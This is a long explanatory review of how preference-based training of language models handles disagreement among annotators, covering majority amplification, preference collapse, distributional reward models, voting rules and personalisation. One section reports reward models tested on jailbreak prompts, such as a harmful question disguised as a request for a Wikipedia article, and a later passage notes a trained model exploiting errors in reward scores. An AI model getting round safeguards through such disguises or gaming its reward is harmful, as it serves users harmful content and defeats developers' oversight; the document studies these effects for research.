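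Recording which answers came from the same person is not enough if training doesn't use that information. Gölz and colleagues proved that their lower bound of about η/2 still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each person makes several comparisons, because both methods pool everyone's choices.

### Asking for ratings

Ratings are the most direct way to measure strength of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on people's satisfaction converges to their average satisfaction with each response, even when the model has no information about who gave each rating. In the grant example, the model would learn the correct difference of 0.12.

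That result holds only if everyone reports satisfaction on the same scale. Suppose that low-income students avoid the ends of the scale and report their gain of 1 as only 0.3. The average reported change is then 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02, and the regression favours leaving the grant out. Random errors in ratings average out over many people, but a difference in how two groups use the scale does not.

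### Timing the choice

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take contains information that the choice alone lacks. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use these response times to estimate average satisfaction from one anonymous choice per person.

Their method relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. A person's leaning starts at zero and moves randomly, with a steady drift towards the response they value more. They decide when their leaning reaches +b for one response or −b for the other. A larger difference in satisfaction makes the drift faster, so choices are quicker and more consistent. If decision times are ignored, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry with a choice sharpness of 2b.

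Echenique and colleagues convert each response time into a weight, make it positive or negative according to the choice, and average the results. With b = 1.25, the value in their simulations, a choice gets a weight of 1.70 after 0.5 units of time, 0.47 after 1 unit, and 0.04 after 2 units. A single weight is weak evidence of a person's preference, since an indifferent annotator sometimes decides quickly by chance. But an indifferent annotator is equally likely to pick either response, so the positive and negative weights cancel on average. The method estimates b from the same data, based on how rare very fast choices are.

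If the model is right, the estimate converges to the population's average preference, and choosing the response it rates highest has a distortion of 1. In simulations, the error kept shrinking as the data grew, while the error of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices alone levelled off.

Standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times, so the test on human data used choices about money. The 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum the same day and a larger one after a delay of between a day and a year. Echenique and colleagues fitted each participant's preferences separately, averaged them, and tested how well they could recover the direction of this average from anonymous samples, with and without response times. The cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, reached about 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994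 with choices alone. Response times therefore reduced the angular error from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. This supports the use of response times, but choices alone were nearly right for these participants.

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that everyone is equally cautious. If they aren't, an annotator who decides quickly by habit would look like someone with strong preferences. Reading time is a bigger obstacle, because AI responses can run to hundreds of words, whereas a choice between two sums of money takes little reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for time spent on anything other than deciding, and for differences in caution, but they have not tested them on people reading AI responses.

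## Which behaviour does the trained model settle on?

Preference-based training can turn a narrow majority among annotators into nearly uniform behaviour. How uniform the behaviour becomes depends on the strength of optimisation and on which responses the base model already favoured. The base model's existing tendencies can outweigh the annotators' preferences. Experiments show that the choice of annotators also changes the trained model, but some of the reported benefits of keeping disagreement in the data have simpler explanations.

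### From a 55% majority to 98% of responses

As Halpern and colleagues set out, the best trade-off between reward and the penalty for leaving the base model is

trained probability of y ∝ base probability of y × exp(β × r(y))

where ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each value by the sum over all responses gives the actual probabilities. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so extra probability must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating the objective gives its worth for response y:

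r(y) − (1/β) × (log(trained probability / base probability) + 1)

Setting this to the same constant for every response and rearranging gives the formula.

If the base model gives responses A and B equally often and 55% of annotators prefer A, the reward gap is log(55/45), or 0.20. The trained model is then (55/45)^β times as likely to give A as B. It gives A 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20.

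*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1, so β, their inverse, is usually between 10 and 100. At β = 10, a response that 80% of annotators prefer appears 99.9999% of the time. At β = 100, a response that only 51% prefer appears 98% of the time.

Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Keeping only the majority label for each comparison therefore amplifies a majority by widening the reward gap before this step begins. With three annotators per comparison, 57% of the labels kept favour A, the gap grows to 0.30, and A's share at β = 10 rises from 88% to 95%.

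The trained model may settle on a response other than the one most people prefer. In the earlier example with long, medium and one-line answers, the reward model ranked the medium answer first although 55% of people preferred the long one. At β = 10, a base model that gave all three equally often would give the medium answer 99.5% of the time after training.

All these percentages describe the optimum. Training can stop well short of it, and a real network may be unable to produce the optimal distribution.

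### What the base model contributes

The formula multiplies the base model's tendencies by the influence of annotators' votes, so the votes only shift those tendencies. The table shows how often the trained model gives A when 55% of annotators prefer it.

| Base model gives A | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
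| 1% | 1% | 7% | 36% |

If the base model gives A only 10% of the time, the trained model gives B more often than A at β = 10, even though most annotators prefer A. Weak optimisation does worst in this case, although it exactly matches the vote when the base model is balanced.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained model virtually disregards a minority's preferences. They show that this can happen even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. A response that the base model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. Replacing the KL divergence with related measures of distance does not solve the problem, because the trained model's probability for each response is still the base model's probability multiplied by some factor.

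To see how unbalanced base models are, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. With both Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, one response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is the reason. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so it shrinks rapidly as the response gets longer.

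If length is the reason, the measurement exaggerates the imbalance in behaviour. Suppose a base model gives a short answer half the time, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and a long answer half the time, spread evenly over a million wordings. Each short wording is then 10,000 times as likely as each long one. Comparing one wording of each kind would make the model appear to favour short answers 99.99% of the time, although users would see both kinds equally often. How often users see an answer depends on the total probability of all its wordings.

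Researchers also disagree about what causes collapse. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune carefully. The formula supports parts of both views. Without any penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, even if only 51% of people prefer it, as Xiao and colleagues themselves point out. The penalty limits this effect, but it pulls the model towards the base model's behaviour rather than towards the split among annotators.

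### Matching the split

Xiao and colleagues propose a correction called preference matching. It replaces the penalty with a bonus equal to the negative logarithm of a response's probability, which averages to the entropy, a standard measure of variety. The optimum becomes

trained probability of y ∝ exp(r(y))

The base model no longer affects the result, and if annotators split 55/45 in favour of A, the trained model produces A 55% of the time. The team proved that no other kind of bonus achieves this, apart from variants that leave the optimum unchanged.

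But the base model also keeps the text readable. Without it, training can spread probability across every possible string of tokens, and nearly all of them are meaningless. High perplexity generally indicates unnatural text, and when the team trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. They therefore limited the correction to responses that are reasonably likely under the base model and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

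This version brought the trained models closer to the reward models' preferences. The mismatch, measured as KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But this measure again compares individual wordings, and it tests agreement with a reward model rather than with people. The Llama model's responses also more than doubled in average length, from 108 to 254, and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Entropy was lower than with standard training in every setting reported for this model, which is surprising for a method designed to increase variety.

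Slocum and colleagues keep the base model's influence but control it separately. Their method has one weight for variety, a, and another for staying close to the base model, b, and its optimum is

trained probability of y ∝ (base probability of y)^(b/a) × exp(r(y)/a)

In standard training, a and b are equal. Setting a to 1 gives each response a share proportional to its support, adjusted for how likely the base model was to produce it.

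Slocum and colleagues tested their method on requests for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. A model trained with DPO often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Sampling less likely words more often made the stories more varied but filled them with non-words. The new method increased variety with much less damage. It worked best between standard training and proportional shares, because quality began to fall when they pushed for more variety.

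### When should a model amplify the majority?

Amplifying the majority is useful if disagreement comes from mistakes. If one response is better and 16% of choices are errors, a model that matched the data would give the worse response 16% of the time. Slocum and colleagues suggest that such noise may explain why proportional shares performed worse in their tests. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

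Even when people want different things, matching the split does not satisfy more of them. Suppose that 55% of users want A, 45% want B, and each asks once. A model that always gives A satisfies 55% of users. A model that gives A 55% of the time satisfies

0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%

Users who want B now get it 45% of the time instead of never, but users who want A get it only 55% of the time. That may be fairer, but users are slightly worse off on average.

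The case for variety is stronger when people see several responses. Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another. At β = 10, ten attempts would include the less popular technique at least once only about 16% of the time, compared with 99% for a model that matched the split. If only that technique works, the model at β = 10 would usually fail all ten attempts.

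Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If rewards reflect these proportions, training at β = 10 would make a balanced base model recommend the minimum wage 99.996% of the time. Each answer might suit its recipient reasonably well, but millions of people would get the same recommendation on a public question.

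### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues, who found modest differences in how groups rate responses, also tested how those differences affect a trained model. They used DPO to train seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters and little or no safety filtering, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. An automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the models' responses for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

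| Ratings used for training | Compared with | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant and specific to the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no detectable difference to emotional awareness.

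The results show that the choice of raters affects the model, but not which raters produce a better one. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, so the groups had different standards. GPT-4o-mini scored all the trained models by a single standard. Two human experts agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but the groups themselves did not judge the models trained on their ratings. Black participants, for example, might have found the model trained on their own ratings more emotionally aware.

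### Keeping every rating

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement over toxicity. They had 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses on a five-point scale, or about three per response. The table shows how much each method changed the models' toxicity compared with no training. The number of ratings for unanimous responses is estimated from the average rate of disagreement across the five qualities in the study.

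| Method | Ratings in the training set | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes suppress minority perspectives. But the full set was also about three times as large as the majority-vote set, and the extra data alone could have helped. Training on only the unanimous responses probably did poorly for a similar reason, since that set was only about a seventh the size of the majority-vote set.

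Averaging is a fairer comparison because, like majority voting, it used one rating per response. It reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority voting and performed about as well as keeping every rating, so dataset size cannot be the main reason majority voting did badly. The loss of disagreement cannot be the main reason either, because averaging also removes it. An average of 3 can come from three people who all chose 3 or from people who chose 1, 3 and 5.

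A more likely reason is that majority voting works poorly with three annotators and five options. If they choose 1, 4 and 5, there is no majority and the label is a random pick from the three. The average, 3.3, rounds to 3 and reflects everyone's answer. This would explain why majority voting did barely better than using one annotator's rating. The result is weak evidence about majority labels for choices between two responses, where three annotators always produce a majority unless they can call a tie.

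The amount of detail in the ratings also seems to matter. When the team converted the five-point ratings to three points, the reduction in toxicity fell from 0.242 to 0.225, and with two points it fell to 0.198. The two-point version dropped neutral ratings, so it also had less data. Still, these results are a reason to be careful about reducing graded judgements to wins and losses before training.

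Some people value lower toxicity more than others do. Men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, so a response that one person wants a model to avoid may seem harmless or usefully blunt to another. A method that minimizes GPT-4o-mini's toxicity score serves people who share that aim. To show that keeping every rating helps people with minority views, the team would have had to measure how satisfied those people were with the resulting model.

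Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but training on toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together reduced it by only 0.159. The model trained on both was not detectably more emotionally aware than the one trained on toxicity ratings alone. The two goals hardly conflict, since training on emotional awareness alone also lowered toxicity, by about 0.15.

### Two instructions in one dataset

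Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness half of Anthropic's early dataset, one on the harmlessness half and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response, for example by disguising a harmful question as a request for a Wikipedia article. For each jailbreak, the reward models scored one safe and one harmful response. The team also checked, on ordinary prompts, how often the models scored the response people had chosen as more helpful above the other.

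| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone almost always preferred the safe response, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness kept most of the ability to judge helpfulness, but it still preferred the harmful response on a quarter of the jailbreaks.

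Mixing two instructions acts like mixing two groups of people because the reward model sees neither the instruction nor the annotator. Suppose that 80% of annotators would pick the harmful response to a certain prompt as more helpful, and 10% would pick it as less harmful. With equal numbers of labels, it wins

(80% + 10%) / 2 = 45%

of the comparisons. A population in which 45% of people always want the harmful response would produce the same data, although here a single person could follow both instructions perfectly. The safe response leads by 0.20, and a balanced base model trained at β = 10 would still give the harmful one 12% of the time. If helpfulness labels made up 60% of the data instead of half, the harmful response would win 52% of comparisons and appear 69% of the time. The number of labels collected under each instruction has become a safety policy, perhaps without anyone intending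 it.

In practice, the prompt often contains clues about which instruction applied, but jailbreaks make harmful requests look ordinary. The experiment covered only reward models, so the 25.1% is not the rate at which a finished chatbot would give harmful responses. That rate would depend on the size of the reward gaps, the optimisation strength and the base model.

Conflicting instructions are easier to handle than disagreement between annotators if the developer records which instruction applied to each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the developer could then train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide explicitly how to combine them. This is impossible if annotators interpret the same instruction differently without saying so.

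### A simulation with three groups

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested how pooling preferences affects groups that want different styles. They simulated 60 raters in three equal groups. One group preferred concise responses of 20 to 35 words, another preferred detailed responses of 60 to 90 words, and the third preferred technical and formal responses of 40 to 60 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time and produced 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

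Gopinadh and colleagues sorted raters into three clusters. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices predicted 56.2%, 41.2% and 40.3% of the clusters' choices, while models trained separately for each cluster predicted 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1%. The researchers conclude that averaging lets a majority dominate minorities.

The simulation is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the best-served group, which the paper calls the majority, had the same number of raters as each of the other two. The pooled model was also right only 46.9% of the time overall, which is worse than a coin toss. Averaging alone should not cause this, since a model that always matched the preference of the larger share of raters would be right at least half the time.

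The small dataset is a more likely cause. The reward model had 768 inputs but only about 730 training comparisons, so it could easily pick up accidental patterns. With only about 240 test comparisons, 46.9% is compatible with guessing. The separate models did better with even less data each, so the conflict between groups made learning harder. But the simulation cannot show how strongly pooling favours one group over another, and it did not include training a language model on the rewards.

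### Whose opinions do models express?

Studies of existing models mostly find that their opinions are closer to some groups' than to others'. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) summarises earlier evaluations in which models trained with RLHF were closest in their views to liberal, high-income and well-educated respondents. In a comparison of 24 models, most conversational ones gave left-of-centre answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models' answers to World Values Survey questions were closer to public opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. This fits the lean towards secular values and self-expression that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found.

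Models also seem to express these opinions too uniformly. Xiao and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which models often assigned more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion, even though the population was divided. Strong optimisation would produce this, but a model could also be this one-sided before preference-based training.

None of these results shows that annotators caused the lean. A model's opinions may also come from its training text, worked examples or the developer's own policies. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) offers more direct evidence of what training can change. Its models leaned left at the start, and further training on left-wing or right-wing views moved them in the intended direction on most issues. Training on right-wing views had a much stronger effect because the models had further to move. But almost all the models, including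 those trained on right-wing views, still leaned left when asked to write opinionated summaries. The formula predicts this kind of persistence when a base model starts far to one side.

Asking a model to answer from another point of view sometimes brings its answers closer to that view. In the study of global opinion, asking in a country's language brought the answers closer to its speakers' views in over 82% of 240 tests. But the models in the evaluations of RLHF still matched underrepresented groups poorly, even when told which group to represent.

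In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) tested this more closely with real people's choices between policy proposals. They gave three families of open-weight models the profiles of 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil, and had the models choose as each person would. On one set of Chilean choices, the models' choices matched the person's 53% to 61% of the time. Always picking the more popular proposal would have matched 68% of the time.

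The simulated people were also far too similar to one another. The researchers used each person's choices to place them on a two-dimensional map, with similar preferences close together. In the main comparisons, the simulated people's positions varied only 0.4% to 10.5% as much as the real people's. Swapping the order of the proposals changed 12% to 31% of the models' choices, so part of the variation came from that order.

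Clearer prompts made the political divisions more realistic but did not restore the missing variety. The profiles gave people's political position as a number, and in Chile one model's left-right divisions over the proposals were roughly the reverse of real people's (a correlation of about −0.45). Telling the model which end of the scale was left raised the correlation to about 0.4. However, the model matched individual people's choices only about four percentage points more often, and the simulated Chileans became even more alike.

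The study shows that a model can reproduce a familiar political divide while missing most of the differences between the people on each side. It did not compare the models with versions without preference-based training, so it cannot show whether that training removed the variety.

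## Can training make room for people who differ?

Training can accommodate people who differ, but it requires either information that ordinary preference data often lack or a decision that data can't settle. A developer can have the reward model record how divided people are, combine their choices by a different rule, give different people different answers, or write down in advance what the model should do. Most of the evidence comes from reward models, simulations and proofs. Researchers have rarely asked people with minority preferences whether the finished model serves them better.

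### Keeping the spread in the reward model

The smallest change is to train on soft labels, which keep the share of annotators who chose each response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared them with majority labels using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the MultiPref data. On the PPE-P benchmark, the soft-label model was right 59.3% of the time and the majority-label model 57.1%. They differed more in how well their confidence matched the results. This was measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. The soft-label model scored 0.236 and the majority-label model 0.295, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would score by always answering 50%. But on the RewardBench benchmark, the majority-label model was more accurate, at 75.9% to 71.7%, so soft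 labels do not reliably make a reward model more accurate.

If the model gives each response a single score, it can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between two scores, so an even split among raters still looks the same as general indifference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that give each response a distribution of scores instead. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a spread s for each response, and predicts

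P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which replaces the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. The loss for each comparison is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the winning response. Another version learns a probability for each of a set of evenly spaced scores.

Suppose a safe response has a mean score of 1 and a spread of 0.2, while a harmful one has a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 2. The harmful response has the wider spread because annotators judging helpfulness like it and those judging harmlessness do not. The model predicts that the harmful response wins 60% of comparisons. A cautious developer can rank responses by a low point of the distribution instead of the mean. At the 1% point, 2.33 spreads below the mean, the safe response scores about 0.5 and the harmful one about −3.2.

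Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the jailbreaks where an ordinary reward model, trained on both kinds of label, preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time.

| Reward model | Ranked by | Harmful response preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread | 1% point | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ladder of scores | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
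| Ladder of scores | 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution by itself made the results slightly worse. Optimising for the low end of the distribution produced the improvement, with little or no loss of helpfulness. The distributions also showed that the data mixed two instructions, although nobody had labelled them. In the version with a mean and a spread, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone, and only 53% with both. Like the baseline results, these are for reward models, not a finished chatbot.

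Ranking by the low end protects people from responses they would strongly dislike, but it doesn't help people who badly want something that others find mildly annoying. In the Pell Grant example, suppose everyone's satisfaction is 0 when the response omits the grant. The response that covers the grant has a low point of −0.1, so the cautious rule ranks it below the one that omits it.

### What the spread means

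A model cannot learn the size of the spread from wins and losses alone. Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. Graded answers help. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat a difference in reward of less than 0.5 as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The table applies these limits to two pairs of responses. In both, 69% of people would choose A if they had to pick one.

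| Answer | Mean difference 0.5, spread 1 | Mean difference 1, spread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 16% | 40% |
| A slightly better | 34% | 20% |
| Tie | 34% | 17% |
| B slightly better | 14% | 12% |
| B significantly better | 2% | 11% |

These pairs would look identical in a dataset that recorded only wins and losses. The graded answers show that only the pair with the larger spread drew strong feelings from many people on both sides.

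Zhang and colleagues trained their model to match the full distribution of annotators' answers, allowing for people judging similar responses alike. They used AUROC to measure how well it identified pairs of responses that divided annotators. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair above a randomly chosen agreed one. On MultiPref, it rose from 0.46 for an ordinary reward model, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.62, while accuracy in predicting annotators' choices stayed at 66%. With the earlier loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues, AUROC was 0.55 and accuracy only 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove divided pairs or handle them specially during training, but they did not train a language model this way.

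Many datasets have no graded answers, so Fang and colleagues add two rough labels, called anchors, to each response. One records whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and the other whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the shares of positive labels. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If it passes them 69% and 31% of the time, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. Training minimises the soft-label loss plus a weighted loss for predicting the anchors.

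With MultiPref, the best version reached 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for ordinary soft labels. The gains did not always carry over to PPE-P, where one version scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% for ordinary soft labels. A small language model trained with the anchored reward models stayed stable, while one trained with the version that had a mean and spread but no anchors soon began to exploit errors in the reward scores.

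However, the anchor labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, not from people. The ordinary models didn't have these labels, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger system's knowledge. A single judge's score also doesn't show how much people disagree about a response. The team measured success in training with yet another reward model's score, which is a reasonable test of general quality but not of whether anyone with an unusual preference benefited.

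### Changing how choices are combined

A record of disagreement does not settle which response should win. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed losses that make a reward model follow voting rules other than Borda. One approximates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. Its loss for a comparison is

σ(−(score of winner − score of loser) / τ)

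When τ is small, this is close to 1 if the model ranks the pair incorrectly and close to 0 if correctly, so the model gains nothing by widening a gap that is already correct. In the earlier example with long, medium and one-line answers, the ranking with the long answer first contradicts an average of 0.90 out of three choices per person, while the ranking that an ordinary reward model learns contradicts 1.00. The Kemeny rule therefore puts the majority winner first. It can still reverse the order of two responses when a third is added. An and colleagues tested their losses only on synthetic data.

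Nash learning drops the single score. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer one to the other. Two language models then compete to produce the response that more people prefer. The goal is an equilibrium, a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. In practice, they train the model against a blend of its current and original versions, using the predicted preference as the reward.

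The game matters most when majorities form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one group prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. If the groups are equally large, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each with two-thirds of the choices. A model that always gave the same answer would lose to a rival that gave the answer that beats that one, so at equilibrium the model gives each answer a third of the time.

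Now suppose the group that prefers B to A shrinks to 30% and the others grow to 35% each. With Nash learning, the equilibrium shifts only slightly, to 35% for A, 35% for B and 30% for C. Training on a reward model can switch suddenly between answers. The reward model would put A narrowly first, and without a penalty for moving away from the base model, training would produce A every time. If that group were instead slightly larger than the others, training would produce B every time.

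Its distortion guarantee of about η/2 also holds whatever base model the developer starts from and however the developer samples comparisons. Brodkey and colleagues set out a short version of the argument. For two responses that give a person satisfaction u and v, both between 0 and 1,

P(picks the first) − P(picks the second) ≤ 2η × (u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½) / η

Let the first response come from the Nash-trained model, with average satisfaction W, and the second from the best alternative, with average satisfaction W*. No alternative beats the Nash-trained model, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. Then W/4 is at least ℓW*, so W*/W is at most 1/(4ℓ). This equals the lower bound for any method that has only one comparison per person.

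The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more reliably, and it disappears when they never err. It also does not protect minorities as such. Halpern and colleagues note that if one response is a strict majority winner, the equilibrium always gives that response. In the earlier example, the 45% of people who want a short answer would always get the long one. Near-copies of a response can also change the result, although exact copies do not.

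### Proportional shares and the worst-off group

A developer who wants minorities to appear in the model's answers can ask for that directly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment. Suppose that a group makes up a share w of the population and favours response y. The condition is

probability of y / w ≥ α

With α = 1, each group's favourite appears at least in proportion to the group's share. With α = 0.8, a group of 45% is guaranteed its favourite at least 36% of the time. The paper also proposes a limit on how far a group can manipulate the result.

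The three approaches give very different results for the earlier population with a cycle. In that population, 45% rank the answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, A, B. The row for a standard reward model assumes strong optimisation and a balanced base model.

| Method | A | B | C | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
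| Standard reward model | about 0% | about 100% | about 0% | 45% | 10% |
| Nash learning | 80% | 10% | 10% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Proportional shares | 45% | 45% | 10% | 41.5% | 29% |

Nash learning gives A most of the time because B, the response most likely to beat C, narrowly loses to A. No other model can beat this one in a vote, but it gives four times as many users their last choice as the standard method does. Whether that is bad depends on how much people dislike their last choice, which these rankings do not measure. Proportional shares give both large groups an equal chance, but most users still do not get their favourite.

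Other methods try to improve results for the worst-off group. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF may follow the majority's preferences and ignore a minority's. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, learns separate rewards for different groups and maximises the average reward of whichever group has the lowest. Suppose that 90% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while 10% value them the other way round. Always giving A yields an average of 0.9 but leaves the minority with nothing. The max-min solution gives each response half the time, so both groups average 0.5 and the overall average falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

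The majority clearly loses out in this example, but there is also a measurement problem. The minority's choices would fit equally well if both of its scores were 1 higher. The minority would then seem to get at least 1 whatever the model did, the majority would count as the worst-off group, and the max-min solution would be to give A every time. A developer therefore has to decide how to compare the groups' satisfaction before the method can identify which group is worst off.

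### Giving different people different answers

Much of the conflict disappears if people do not have to share one answer. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user who prefer opposite responses, each valuing their favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats both types alike has an average satisfaction of 0.5, while a policy that gives each type its favourite raises the average to 1.

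Users belong to several groups at once, and training a separate model for every combination would leave very little data for each model. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that maintains a mix of responses for each group, combines the mixes for a user's groups, and updates them after that user's comparison. With enough data, the method gives every listed group the distortion guarantee of Nash learning. On the coffee ratings, it lowered the average distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08.

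The developer has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, both in training and in use. Precision depends on the number of comparisons from each group, so a group that makes up 1% of users needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total as the whole population would need for the same precision. Group membership must also help predict what people want, or the worst-case guarantee cannot improve. Toxicity ratings from the United States and Germany suggest that gender or politics alone would often predict this poorly, because members of the same group disagreed so much.

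An alternative is to learn from each user. Halpern and colleagues explain that few users provide enough data for a model of their own, so methods usually learn a small set of shared reward components and estimate how much weight each person gives to them. A few choices may be enough to identify a simple preference, such as one for short answers. But real responses differ in length, tone and content at once, so working out which difference led to a choice takes more data.

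In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for personalisation in general, on the grounds that an aggregate reward serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, training favours directness for everyone, and someone in the minority on several such traits gets a model that suits them poorly on each. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement (some people gain and nobody loses) and cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. Computing demands need not prevent it, since one system can serve thousands of small user-specific adapters on a single graphics processor.

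The claim that nobody loses holds only if the system infers each user's preferences correctly, since a person it gets wrong could be better off with the standard answer. Gârbacea responds to the objection that preferences are unstable by separating lasting traits, such as a liking for plain language, from temporary states, such as being in a hurry. This distinction is sensible, but making it requires repeated observations of the same person.

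Privacy is a harder objection. A system that adapts well needs a detailed profile of its user, and Gârbacea acknowledges that such a system could infer political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from seemingly innocent choices about style. The same profile would help anyone who wanted to manipulate the user. Gârbacea proposes collecting less data and letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned. These measures limit the damage, but they cannot remove the risk while the profile exists.

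A personalised model could also repeat a user's opinions back to them. Shapira and colleagues suspected that people may favour agreement more when they judge responses to their own prompts, which is where most personal feedback would come from. Gârbacea argues that many people do not want to live in a filter bubble, and that a system could learn this preference or follow a rule requiring it to show different views. Aggregated training has the opposite danger of producing uniform answers, which can also narrow debate. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions, but this does not show that personalised answers would widen debate.

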